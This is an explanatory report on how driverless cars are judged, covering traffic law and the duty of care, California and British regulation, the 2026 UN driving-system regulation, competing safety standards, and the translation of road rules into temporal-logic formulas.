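# Acceptable behaviour for driverless cars: traffic law, road hazards and judgement

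## What a driverless car must get right, and who decides

A driverless car drives itself on public roads with no person inside responsible for the driving. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs such cars as taxis in several American cities. Regulators call the sensors and software that do the driving an automated driving system (ADS). Before the system carries a passenger, its makers can test many things, such as whether it stops at red lights, keeps under the speed limit and brakes for a child who runs out between parked cars. It is harder to say whether a car that passes all those tests also drives acceptably, and engineers, lawyers and regulators have given different answers.

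### How a driving system works

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars there, lists the tasks the car takes over from a person in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. These are steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights and horn. The list does not include choosing the destination or the time of the trip.

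The software does this work in a loop that repeats many times a second. In the first step, perception, a program uses data from cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to list objects with their types, positions and speeds. A second program predicts where each moving object will go. The motion planner then picks a path and a speed for the car and turns them into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that looks about ten seconds ahead and searches for the best path. The planner rejects any path that breaks a hard constraint, such as avoiding a collision, and ranks the rest by criteria such as how harshly the car would have to brake.

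Suppose a car travels at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) and a cyclist rides 60 metres ahead at 10 mph (4.5 metres a second). The gap shrinks by 8.9 metres every second, so the car would reach the cyclist in just under seven seconds, well within the planner's ten-second horizon. The planner must therefore decide now whether to slow down behind the cyclist or pass, and passing depends on a prediction about oncoming traffic. Errors at one stage can affect the next. If the perception program labels a stationary cyclist as a signpost, the car will predict that the object will stay still, and the planner may leave too little room.

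When the planner finds no acceptable path, the car can request help from remote assistants, who respond to its queries or suggest a path but usually don't steer it. The California rules distinguish them from remote drivers, who brake and steer in real time.

Every driving system also has operating limits, called its operational design domain, which are the places, speeds and weather it was designed for. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a maker to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside those limits, and to describe what they will do if conditions change during a trip, for example if fog comes down. One common answer is a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a stop, that a car enters when it cannot or should not continue. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops, and a stop in the middle lane usually puts other people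 at more risk than one in a side street. California asks makers to explain how a failing car would get clear of moving traffic where practicable.

Operating limits can also conflict with a lawful order. Police who close a motorway may divert lorries onto another road. A human driver with a map would follow the diversion, but California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) concedes that the road may lie outside a driverless lorry's operating limits, so the lorry might have to stop.

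### How traffic law is built

Each American state has its own traffic code, and all of them borrow from a model text, the Uniform Vehicle Code. D'Amato and colleagues find three basic responsibilities underlying these codes: staying in the lane, keeping a reasonable distance from the vehicle in front, and driving at a reasonable speed. More specific rules cover turning, overtaking and giving way.

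Some of the rules are exact. A Florida court held that police had sufficient grounds for a traffic stop when a car stood more than 12 inches from the kerb. Others are loose on purpose, such as the rule that a driver must stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable". Philosophers of law call this looseness open texture, meaning that nobody can fix in advance how such words apply to every case. Many rules also include exceptions. The model code, for instance, bans stopping in a junction except where a driver must do so to avoid conflict with other traffic.

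Drivers have a duty of care, a general legal duty to drive as a reasonable person would, that sits above all the specific rules. Under the model code, every driver must take due care to avoid pedestrians "notwithstanding" anything else in the chapter, and courts have extended a similar duty to other road users. Californian judges explain the duty to juries using the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025): drivers must use reasonable care, keep a lookout, and control their speed and movement. The instruction covers careless conduct even where the state's code has no rule against it.

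The two levels are easiest to see in rules about speed. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 706. Basic Speed Law (Veh. Code, § 22350)* (2025), a reasonable speed depends on traffic, weather, visibility and the state of the road. A companion instruction, Justia's *707. Speed Limit (Veh. Code § 22352)*, makes the posted limit one factor for the jury to consider, so a driver who exceeds it is not necessarily negligent, and one who stays within it still may be. Under the North Carolina jury instruction in UNC School of Government's *Speed Restrictions* (1988), driving slower than the posted limit similarly does not relieve anyone of the duty to slow down further to avoid a collision.

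The posted limit alone does not determine a reasonable speed for either a person or a machine. For example, a driver may be travelling at a 35 mph limit (15.6 metres a second) when fog has cut visibility to 30 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 23 metres before braking begins and, on a dry road, roughly 18 more before it stops. That makes 41 metres, 11 more than the driver can see, so the speed is careless even though it is within the limit. A driving system that sees no further but brakes after half a second would stop in about 25 metres, slightly less than the distance it can see. A reasonable speed for a machine may therefore differ from a reasonable speed for a person.

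In accident law, breaking a safety statute counts against a defendant more than obeying it counts in their favour. Under *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of American law on which judges often draw, a person who breaks a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the breach causes the kind of accident the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. The excuses include having taken reasonable care to comply. California's instruction on speed limits is milder than this general rule. Courts treat safety standards as minimum levels of care, according to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article, so compliance is only one piece of evidence that the defendant was careful. A maker of driverless cars will therefore not win a lawsuit after a crash just by showing a clean record of following the rules.

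The people who apply the law also help decide what counts as acceptable driving. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021), a study of British road rules, sorts what governs behaviour on the road into four layers: the laws of physics, legal rules about what drivers must do, official advice about what they should do, and unwritten habits that drivers share. Police, courts and ordinary common sense manage the gaps between these layers. Speed limits are clearly stated, for example, but police enforce them very unevenly. Courts soften some rules too. The highest criminal court in Texas ruled that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. More generally, a defence of necessity can excuse someone who broke a rule to prevent a greater harm. But few traffic cases reach an appeal court,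 as D'Amato and colleagues point out, and each ruling holds only in its own state, so a developer will often find no ruling on a particular manoeuvre.

### A law for people who can be questioned, fined and jailed

Under this arrangement, police and courts often assess a driver's behaviour after the event. An officer stops a driver and asks what happened, and if the driver disputes the charge, a court weighs the account. One engineer at a self-driving company told Tennant and colleagues, "you cannot work like this in a robotic car. Tell me in advance!"

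Traffic law also presumes that somebody is driving. California's rules define a "driver" as a natural person who controls the vehicle when it is not driving itself, so a car that is driving itself has no driver in that sense. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. According to AutoSpies (2026), a car-news site, police at the time could cite driverless vehicles only for parking violations.

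California has since changed this. From 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Press reports disagreed about whether this amounts to a ticket. The state's announcement said police could "cite" companies, while Wheelfront, another motoring site, stressed that the notice carries no fine and works more like a formal complaint. The heavier threat is that a company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports.

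Thousands of driverless cars may run the same software, so a fault that shows up in one is probably present in the others. A regulator who suspends or restricts a permit because of that fault can therefore halt or limit a whole fleet, whereas suspending a person's driving licence takes only one bad driver off the road. However, a car cannot be jailed, and some penalties for human drivers have no direct equivalent. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, complained to developers in July 2026 about driverless cars that got in the way of emergency crews, it noted that human drivers who do this face fines and even jail (NHTSA, 2026). A California law signed in September 2026 will let cities and counties seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a driverless car blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. Legal 500's *California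 Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) gives July 2028 as the date the law's requirements take effect.

### Who decides

In the United States, two levels of government judge these cars. NHTSA sets safety standards for the vehicle, while the states write traffic law and can require permits. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted the car made by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from parts of eight federal standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. Zoox still needed authorisation from each state before it could launch a service there, according to the law firm Hunton (2026).

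The existing federal standards concern equipment, as does a proposal described in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The proposal, which was open for comment in November 2026, would drop the requirement for hand-operated turn signals in cars that no human can drive and permit cyan lamps that show others when a driving system is in control. Neither the standards nor the proposal specifies how well the car must drive. NHTSA has begun work on that with a three-year, $5 million research consortium meant to supply data for the first federal performance standards. In September 2026 its parent, the Department of Transportation, announced a preliminary notice on such standards as part of a national strategy, but the strategy is not binding.

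For now, the states decide most of what counts as acceptable driving, and California has gone into the most detail. Under rules it adopted in spring 2026, a maker of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it may apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The maker must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". The maker must also certify that its system obeys the state's code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users. After granting a permit, the DMV can still limit the fleet's size and speed, and the areas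 and weather in which it operates.

Other countries divide responsibility differently. Across Europe and in Japan, a national type-approval authority must examine and approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. British law also sets a standard for the driving itself, that of a careful and competent human driver.

### Lawful driving and good driving

Obeying traffic law and handling road hazards correctly may together be necessary for acceptable driving, sufficient for it, both, or neither. A single good manoeuvre that breaks the law would show that they are not both necessary, and a single bad manoeuvre by a car that broke no rule and misjudged no hazard would show that they are not sufficient.

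It helps to distinguish lawful driving from good driving when looking for such cases. The examples in the table are invented, and "lawful" there means only that the car follows the specific rules of the code.

| | Good driving | Bad driving |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | The limit is 30 mph. The car slows to 15 beside an ice-cream van with children around it, then picks up speed again. | Parked vans narrow the road on a bus's side, so the car has priority. It drives on although the bus is already halfway through, and stops safely a metre short. Neither can pass, and the street stays blocked for ten minutes. |
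| **Unlawful** | The car waits at a red light. A lorry behind it is not going to stop in time, the junction is empty, and the car rolls forward across the line out of the way. | The car runs a red light at a busy crossing and a pedestrian has to jump back. |

The bus case is difficult for the view that obeying the law and handling hazards are enough. The car detected the bus, predicted its path and braked in time, but it did not give up a right that was of no use to it. A lawyer might reply that a reasonable driver would have waited, so the car breached its duty of care and was never fully lawful. D'Amato and colleagues take a similar position. They see the code, the duty of care and court rulings together as a social contract that already defines a driver's legal and ethical responsibilities, and they conclude that engineers can build to it with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical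 debate".

If "lawful" is that wide, very little bad driving remains lawful, and lawfulness looks far more plausible as a sufficient standard. The difficulty is then in defining "reasonable", which somebody must turn into metres and seconds before the car goes on the road. Tennant and colleagues doubt that rules can do this. They argue that rules don't fully determine what a driver should do, and that people who learn to drive acquire a skill and a culture along with the rulebook.

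A court judges a single manoeuvre, but a regulator deciding whether to grant a permit has to judge a fleet over millions of miles, and the two can reach different verdicts. Streetsblog USA's opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out that robotaxis can be safer than human drivers overall and still cause serious trouble when an ambulance needs the junction cleared.

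## Choosing the standard a car is judged by

Anyone who licenses a driverless car, insures it or sues its maker needs a standard for judging its driving. A regulator can judge the car against traffic law, human driving, the number of people hurt, or what other road users expect of it. Most official texts now mix these four standards, which matters because the same car can meet one and fail another.

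### Obeying traffic law

Traffic law is an attractive standard because legislators have already written it, it applies to everybody on the road, and a recording will often show whether a car broke it. California requires developers to certify that their systems follow the vehicle code. People who answered a British government call for evidence in 2025 listed obeying traffic law among the marks of careful driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety principles for driverless cars.

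A count of broken rules is a poor measure of danger, though. Suppose car A exceeds a 30 mph limit by 1 mph ten times in a week, while car B runs one red light at a busy crossing. Car A has ten times as many breaches but is much safer. Somebody has to decide how much each breach matters, and a traffic code offers little guidance beyond the size of the penalties. A car can also keep every specific rule and still drive badly, for example by taking its right of way when a bus is already halfway through a gap.

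### Driving as well as a human being

Most people have a rough idea of what good human driving looks like, so a human benchmark covers situations that the code leaves open, but it is difficult to decide which human driver to use. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which finished a four-year review of driverless cars in 2022, consulted on whether a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions recommended that the government set the standard.

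The average crash rate can be much higher than a careful driver's, because a minority of bad drivers causes a large share of the crashes. In a hypothetical city, sober, attentive people drive 90% of the miles and have 2 injury crashes per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted people drive the other 10% and have 22 per million. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 25% below the average but 50% above that of the sober, attentive drivers.

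British law already uses the stricter benchmark, "careful and competent", to test whether a person is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. Courts and police therefore have long practice in applying it, but only to human drivers. The department accepts that driverless cars may do parts of the driving task in ways that look and feel different from human driving, which may bring different risks. A careful human driver is a less certain guide where the car's sensors work better than human sight or the car makes a mistake no person would make.

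In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose judging each crash by comparing what the driverless car did with what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done in its place. The car's maker would be liable for the driving if the car did worse than that driver, much as a negligent person would be, but not otherwise.

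Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second). An attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 20 metres before braking and about 13 more while braking, stopping 7 metres short of the pedestrian. A driverless car that takes 2.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian needs about 46 metres to stop, so it hits them. Under the proposal, its maker is liable even if the rest of the fleet has a good safety record. If the pedestrian had stepped out 25 metres ahead, the attentive driver would also have hit them, at roughly 24 mph, and the court would ask whether the driverless car did any worse.

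A person suing on this basis could argue about the driving without first hiring expensive experts to find the flaw in the software. The proposal is less useful to an official who must decide whether to license a car before it has had any crashes. It also offers little to someone stuck behind a car that blocks the road but injures nobody.

### Counting the people hurt

Developers and their trade bodies often argue from crash statistics. techUK, which represents British technology companies, told the London Assembly that driverless cars deployed abroad have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the average human driver. Such figures support a serious moral argument. Traffic rules exist largely to keep people from being hurt, and if driverless cars do hurt fewer people, every year a regulator spends perfecting the entry test allows some injuries that the cars would have prevented.

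Total injuries can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers in one district injure 100 people a year, of whom 80 are in cars and 20 on foot. Driverless cars replace them and the total falls to 60, with 30 in cars and 30 on foot. Total injuries are down by 40%, but injuries to pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the new cars, are up by 50%. Koopman and Widen regard such a shift of risk onto vulnerable people as a problem even where total harm falls, and they think fleet totals give weak support for a decision to deploy a car in the near term.

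Crash totals also cannot show whether a particular manoeuvre was acceptable, because a car that repeatedly cuts closely in front of cyclists without hitting any of them adds nothing to the injury count.

### Meeting the expectations of other road users

The cyclist in that example would complain of being frightened, and some researchers have tried to build a standard around such complaints. Laura Fraade-Blanar and colleagues proposed "roadmanship" in 2018. A car with good roadmanship drives safely, creates no hazards, responds well to hazards that others create, and moves in ways other people can anticipate. Fraade-Blanar later joined Waymo, and *Being Good (at Driving)* (2025), which she co-wrote, uses "drivership" to mean meeting people's expectations about the behaviour of a driver, human or machine. By this standard, good driving includes fitting in with the traffic as well as avoiding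 crashes.

Too much caution can also frustrate other road users. If vehicles on a main road pass at random, one every six seconds on average, a driver joining from a side road who accepts a five-second gap will wait about 3 seconds on average. A car that requires a twelve-second gap will wait about 26 seconds, holding up everyone queuing behind it. The cautious car has broken no law and is unlikely to hit anybody, but the drivers behind may start to overtake it or pull out recklessly. One respondent to the British call for evidence feared that human drivers would become more aggressive around driverless cars that drove too cautiously.

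*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest recent evidence on what specialists expect of driverless cars. The researchers approached 35 experts and interviewed 18, twelve from universities and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. The interviewers first asked what a driverless car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, then showed a video of one everyday situation.

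In the video, a driverless car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time if it keeps up its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. The opposite lane is empty for the moment, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no legal passing place is in sight. If the car was doing 30 mph and has to follow the cyclist for two miles, that stretch takes eight minutes instead of four. The passenger may be late and the cyclist has a car close behind throughout, although nobody has done anything wrong.

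From the opening questions the researchers drew thirteen kinds of reason:

- **Rules and fairness:** compliance with regulations, social legitimacy, fairness and equality, and adaptation to local culture and norms.
- **Safety and interaction:** reducing risk, and managing interaction with people.
- **The journey and its effects:** efficiency, comfort, acceptance by users and the public, and responsibility for the environment.
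- **The machine and anyone supervising it:** continuous control of the vehicle, handing control back to a person, and keeping driver and system ready to act.

In the cyclist case, the experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law when the context justified it. They made finer trade-offs among efficiency, comfort and public acceptance.

The interviews also show that expectations are hard to turn into a standard, because the experts' expectations conflicted. One thought a car should stop at a red light even when no hazard is present, as a sign of respect for shared norms. Another warned against driving so passively that it disrupts traffic. One wanted cars to adapt to regional habits of giving way, while another wanted them to uphold the law where local habits are unsafe. If most drivers on a road do 38 mph in a 30 mph zone, a standard based only on expectations would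 have the car speed up.

The study is limited as evidence because Suryana and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional networks and the later ones through referrals, and they tested only one scenario. They can report which reasons specialists bring up, but they did not ask cyclists what they thought. A programmer also could not work out from the thirteen reasons how many seconds of delay would justify crossing the line.

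### Britain's ten principles

Britain has gone further than most countries in writing down a combined standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" before the government can authorise it to drive itself. Its maker must have designed or adapted it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally". According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, the Act defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately.

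The Act does not define "safely" in detail, but it requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. These aims set two standards, one based on human drivers and the other on outcomes, and "legally" adds a third.

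On 17 June 2026 the department published a draft statement for public consultation. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. Some respondents to the earlier call for evidence had thought this too low for machines that don't get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, that many of the behaviours suggested for one also described a careful and competent driver, and that a stricter British rule could delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them.

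Five themes recurred when people described careful and competent driving: control of the vehicle; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. The department wrote at least one principle for each, then added others for matters such as fairness between road users and the limits of the machine. The table matches the themes and standards to the principles by content, because the draft does not pair them.

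| Draft principle: the car should | Theme or origin | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Traffic rules | Traffic law |
| 2. Keep control at all times | Vehicle control | Careful human |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | Hazards | Careful human |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Road conditions | Careful human |
| 5. Behave predictably and signal its intentions | Other road users | Expectations |
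| 6. Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate rise in risk for any group | The Act's second aim, and fairness | People hurt |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk | Other road users | Expectations and people hurt |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services and respond to their instructions | Other road users | Traffic law and careful human |
| 9. Drive itself only within its operating limits | Specific to machines | None of the four |
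| 10. Take account of the territory where it operates | Specific to machines | Careful human |

The first principle covers more than the criminal law, because the Highway Code contains official advice as well as legal rules. As drafted, it also has no exception for safety like the one in California's certification. Under the tenth principle, when a developer compares its car with human drivers or trains it on their data, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and "follow traffic rules". Because this standard is based on drivers who obey the law, a company could not easily defend speeding by pointing out that most people speed.

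### Why the draft contains no target number

Some people wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent of them. The department's main objection is that early fleets will be too small to prove whether they meet such a standard.

A pilot of 20 cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year would cover 800,000 miles annually. If careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles, a fleet exactly as safe would average 0.8 crashes a year and have a 45% chance of having none in a given year. A fleet twice as dangerous would average 1.6 and still have a 20% chance of having none. An official who saw no injury crashes in a year therefore could not confidently tell whether the fleet was as safe as careful drivers or twice as dangerous. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles,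 the official would need to see about three million miles without an injury crash, which would take the pilot almost four years.

Benchmarks have their own problems. Safety varies between types of road, and some British police forces have had trouble recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. A crash rate is also a lagging measure, available only after the cars have been authorised and are on the road.

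Behaviour, in contrast, can be tested beforehand in simulation, on a track or on public roads. The British agency that runs driving tests has worked with a vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for driverless cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach to automated lane keeping. It would define "careful and competent" as the proficiency of a driver who qualifies for examiner training. The department adds that the same list of behaviours would help officials decide whether to impose a sanction after a crash.

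The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This is plausible for behaviours an examiner can see, but the argument is weaker for rare situations, because a car could pass every test and then fail in one that no examiner thought to stage. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary of State to assess the whole fleet every year and publish the conclusions, so the cars will again be judged by outcomes once they have driven enough miles for those outcomes to be measured.

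### What the public made of "careful and competent"

The department also commissioned research into whether the phrase means anything to ordinary people. Researchers held six deliberative workshops in three locations. Participants had time to learn about the subject, hear other views and discuss trade-offs before they settled on an opinion.

People moderately supported the benchmark, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was stricter than the standard of an average driver. Many found its wording ambiguous and thought it would need explaining. They tended to describe careful driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom in terms of statistics or outcomes. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

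These results partly support the department's choice of behaviours. Six workshops can show how people reason, but not how many people in Britain hold each view. In a consultation on an earlier government proposal for the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, but they were not a random sample either. A DG Cities survey that the department also cites found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, yet that setting the standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly raise public support.

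### What the draft leaves out, and the response so far

The department considered several other principles but left them out. It thought the ability to drive without a human monitor was already implicit. It would use other parts of the regulatory system to deal with cyber resilience, explainability (whether people can find out why the car acted as it did), seat belts and other risks to passengers, passengers' wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators and sharing lessons from incidents. The statement also does not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person.

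Critics have concentrated on the wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne give their law firm's view that being "considerate around" cyclists, children and disabled people sounds weaker than driving carefully and competently. The firm also wanted cars to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft only has them "seek to" minimise it. The first point has some force, because a driver could arguably be considerate without being careful, for example by passing a child slowly and politely but far too close.

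In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade body techUK broadly supports the draft, including the careful and competent standard and the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets. It asks for further guidance and wants officials to apply the principles flexibly, judging behaviour proportionately and in context. It also wants a public guide to where each excluded subject is handled, so that nobody mistakes an omission for a lack of protection.

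The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In mid-October the department still had to analyse the responses and produce a final statement, which cannot take effect until Parliament approves it. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the government to lay the statement before Parliament in 2027.

### The United Nations regulation

Britain's choice of standard follows an international one. On 24 June 2026 a vehicle-standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted for the first global rules on driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical texts. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and unanimously backed the rules. Under that agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. In the other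 vote, thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this mutual recognition.

The rules still have to pass another stage under the 1958 agreement, although headlines called them adopted. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the draft, numbered Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. With 62 parties, at least 13 would have to object by the end of January 2027 to block it. This timetable is consistent with that of a UNECE official, who expected the regulation to enter into force that month.

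The Department for Transport notes that the text requires a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a draft from January 2026 also required the system to be free from unreasonable risk. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists complying with traffic laws as one part of the driving task, alongside avoiding collisions and carrying out safe fallback manoeuvres when something goes wrong. Makers must support their claims with a safety case, and auditors must check how makers manage safety throughout the system's life.

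The regulation leaves manufacturers considerable freedom over how to show that a car matches a careful human. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would explain how they determine and apply this standard, with allowance for national differences. The guidance does not presume that any one method is better than the others. A British proposal of May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gives two possible methods: comparing behaviours, as Britain plans to do, or building a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a competent and careful person would respond in a defined situation.

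A reference driver can be defined very exactly. Suppose the model takes 1.2 seconds to start braking and then slows by 7 metres a second every second. It is travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph) when a vehicle travelling at 14 cuts in 15 metres ahead. The gap closes by 7.2 metres before the model brakes and by about 2.6 more before the speeds match, leaving about 5 metres. Because the model avoids a crash, a driving system that crashes in this situation has failed. If the vehicle had cut in only 8 metres ahead, the model would have crashed as well. A driving system that starts braking after half a second would avoid that collision too, and so would do better than the model.

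This method works for cut-ins and sudden braking. Suryana and colleagues point out that such cases are ethically straightforward because everyone benefits if the car avoids the crash. A braking model doesn't help when a car is stuck behind a cyclist and the passenger's interest in arriving on time conflicts with the rule against crossing a painted line.

The American government has not said that it will base its own rules on the UN text. Before the vote, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for public comment on the draft and on how the government's position might relate to future action at home. GlobalAutoRegs records plans for at least two rounds of amendments to the text. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, treats the rules as a beginning and not as proof that the technology is sound.

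### How one fleet can pass and fail

Waymo's cars have done well by one standard and failed another. The British consultation paper cites the company's own peer-reviewed research, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles to January 2025. That is a strong result by the standard of people hurt, although it concerns one company on American roads. But a Waymo car also made the illegal U-turn in San Bruno, which broke traffic law even though it barely affects the company's crash rate.

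A fleet can also beat the average driver without matching a careful one, as in the city with 4 crashes per million miles. The four invented fleets below illustrate the remaining conflicts.

| Fleet | Traffic law | Careful and competent driver | Fewer people hurt | Others' expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has half the local injury rate, but makes banned U-turns on empty roads | Fails | Fails | Passes | Mostly passes |
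| Keeps to limits and signals, but brakes hard whenever somebody stands near the kerb, and cars often run into the back of it | Passes on most rules | Fails | May fail | Fails |
| Drives at 38 mph in a 30 mph zone because everyone else does | Fails | Fails | Depends on the crashes | Passes |
| Injures 40% fewer people in total, but 50% more pedestrians | May pass | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The careful and competent driver standard catches all these faults because whoever applies it can consider the law, the injuries and ordinary courtesy as each case requires. This helps explain why both Britain and the UN chose it. But the same discretion means that two officials could judge the same car differently, and a developer cannot know in advance which official will judge its car.

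Britain's ten principles reduce that uncertainty by spelling out what a careful driver does. The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to all ten, but the draft does not say which should take priority when they conflict. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a British road and could overtake only by illegally crossing a line. Under the first principle, the car should stay behind the cyclist. The seventh calls for consideration towards the cyclist, who may dislike being followed for two miles, and the fifth favours behaviour that the drivers queuing behind will understand.

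## Turning traffic law into rules a computer can check

Under both the British and United Nations texts, a driverless car should obey traffic law, so somebody has to restate that law in quantities a motion planner can use, such as position, speed and time. This involves choices the legislators never made.

### From a provision to a formula

The first step is to pick a provision and decide whether it applies to a machine. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of Britain's Highway Code by hand. They set aside a rule for powered wheelchairs, for example, and saw little point in modelling the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. They then built a prototype program that takes a description of the situation from the car and returns the actions the rules require or recommend.

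The second step is to define the terms. Under Rule 226, drivers must use headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", which generally means they cannot see for more than 100 metres. They may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves. Collenette and colleagues turned this into two rules: if visibility is seriously reduced, headlights must be on and fog lights should be on; if visibility is clear, fog lights must be off. In the Code, "must" marks a legal duty and "should" marks advice. The adviser uses only those two labels, so the Code's permission to use fog lights became a recommendation.

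The adviser also leaves the hardest term to the car's own software, which has to judge whether visibility is "seriously reduced". If an engineer sets the threshold at 100 metres and drifting fog keeps shifting visibility between 95 and 105, the fog lights will flash on and off. The engineer can prevent this by switching them on below 100 metres and off above, say, 150, but has to invent the second number because Rule 226 doesn't give one.

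Most of the Code's rules do not apply in an emergency, so Collenette and colleagues label each rule as "standard" or "emergency". A police officer directing traffic overrides a temporary sign, which overrides a permanent sign, which overrides the everyday rules. The adviser does not model this order of priority or check whether its recommendations conflict, so the car still needs a way to rank them.

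The fourth step is to write the rule as a formula. Many traffic rules depend on the order and timing of events, and engineers often write these in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "until" and "within three seconds" to ordinary statements of fact. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least *d* metres from the vehicle in front, except that it has three seconds to recover after another vehicle cuts in. In temporal logic this becomes:

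**G ( gap < d → O[0,3] cut-in )**

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and O[0,3] means "at some moment in the past three seconds". The formula allows a gap shorter than *d* only if another vehicle has cut in during the past three seconds. A similar-sounding formula, which requires the car to restore the gap within three seconds of losing it, would let a car tailgate all day as long as it dropped back for an instant every three seconds.

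Researchers have translated German motorway rules in this way, and later the rules for urban junctions, according to a 2025 survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. One variant, Signal Temporal Logic, also gives the margin by which a car passes or fails. If *d* is 25.7 metres and the smallest gap is 40 metres, the car passes by 14.3 metres. If the smallest gap is 24.2 metres, it fails by 1.5 metres. An official can use the margin to separate trivial breaches from serious ones, which a count of violations alone does not allow.

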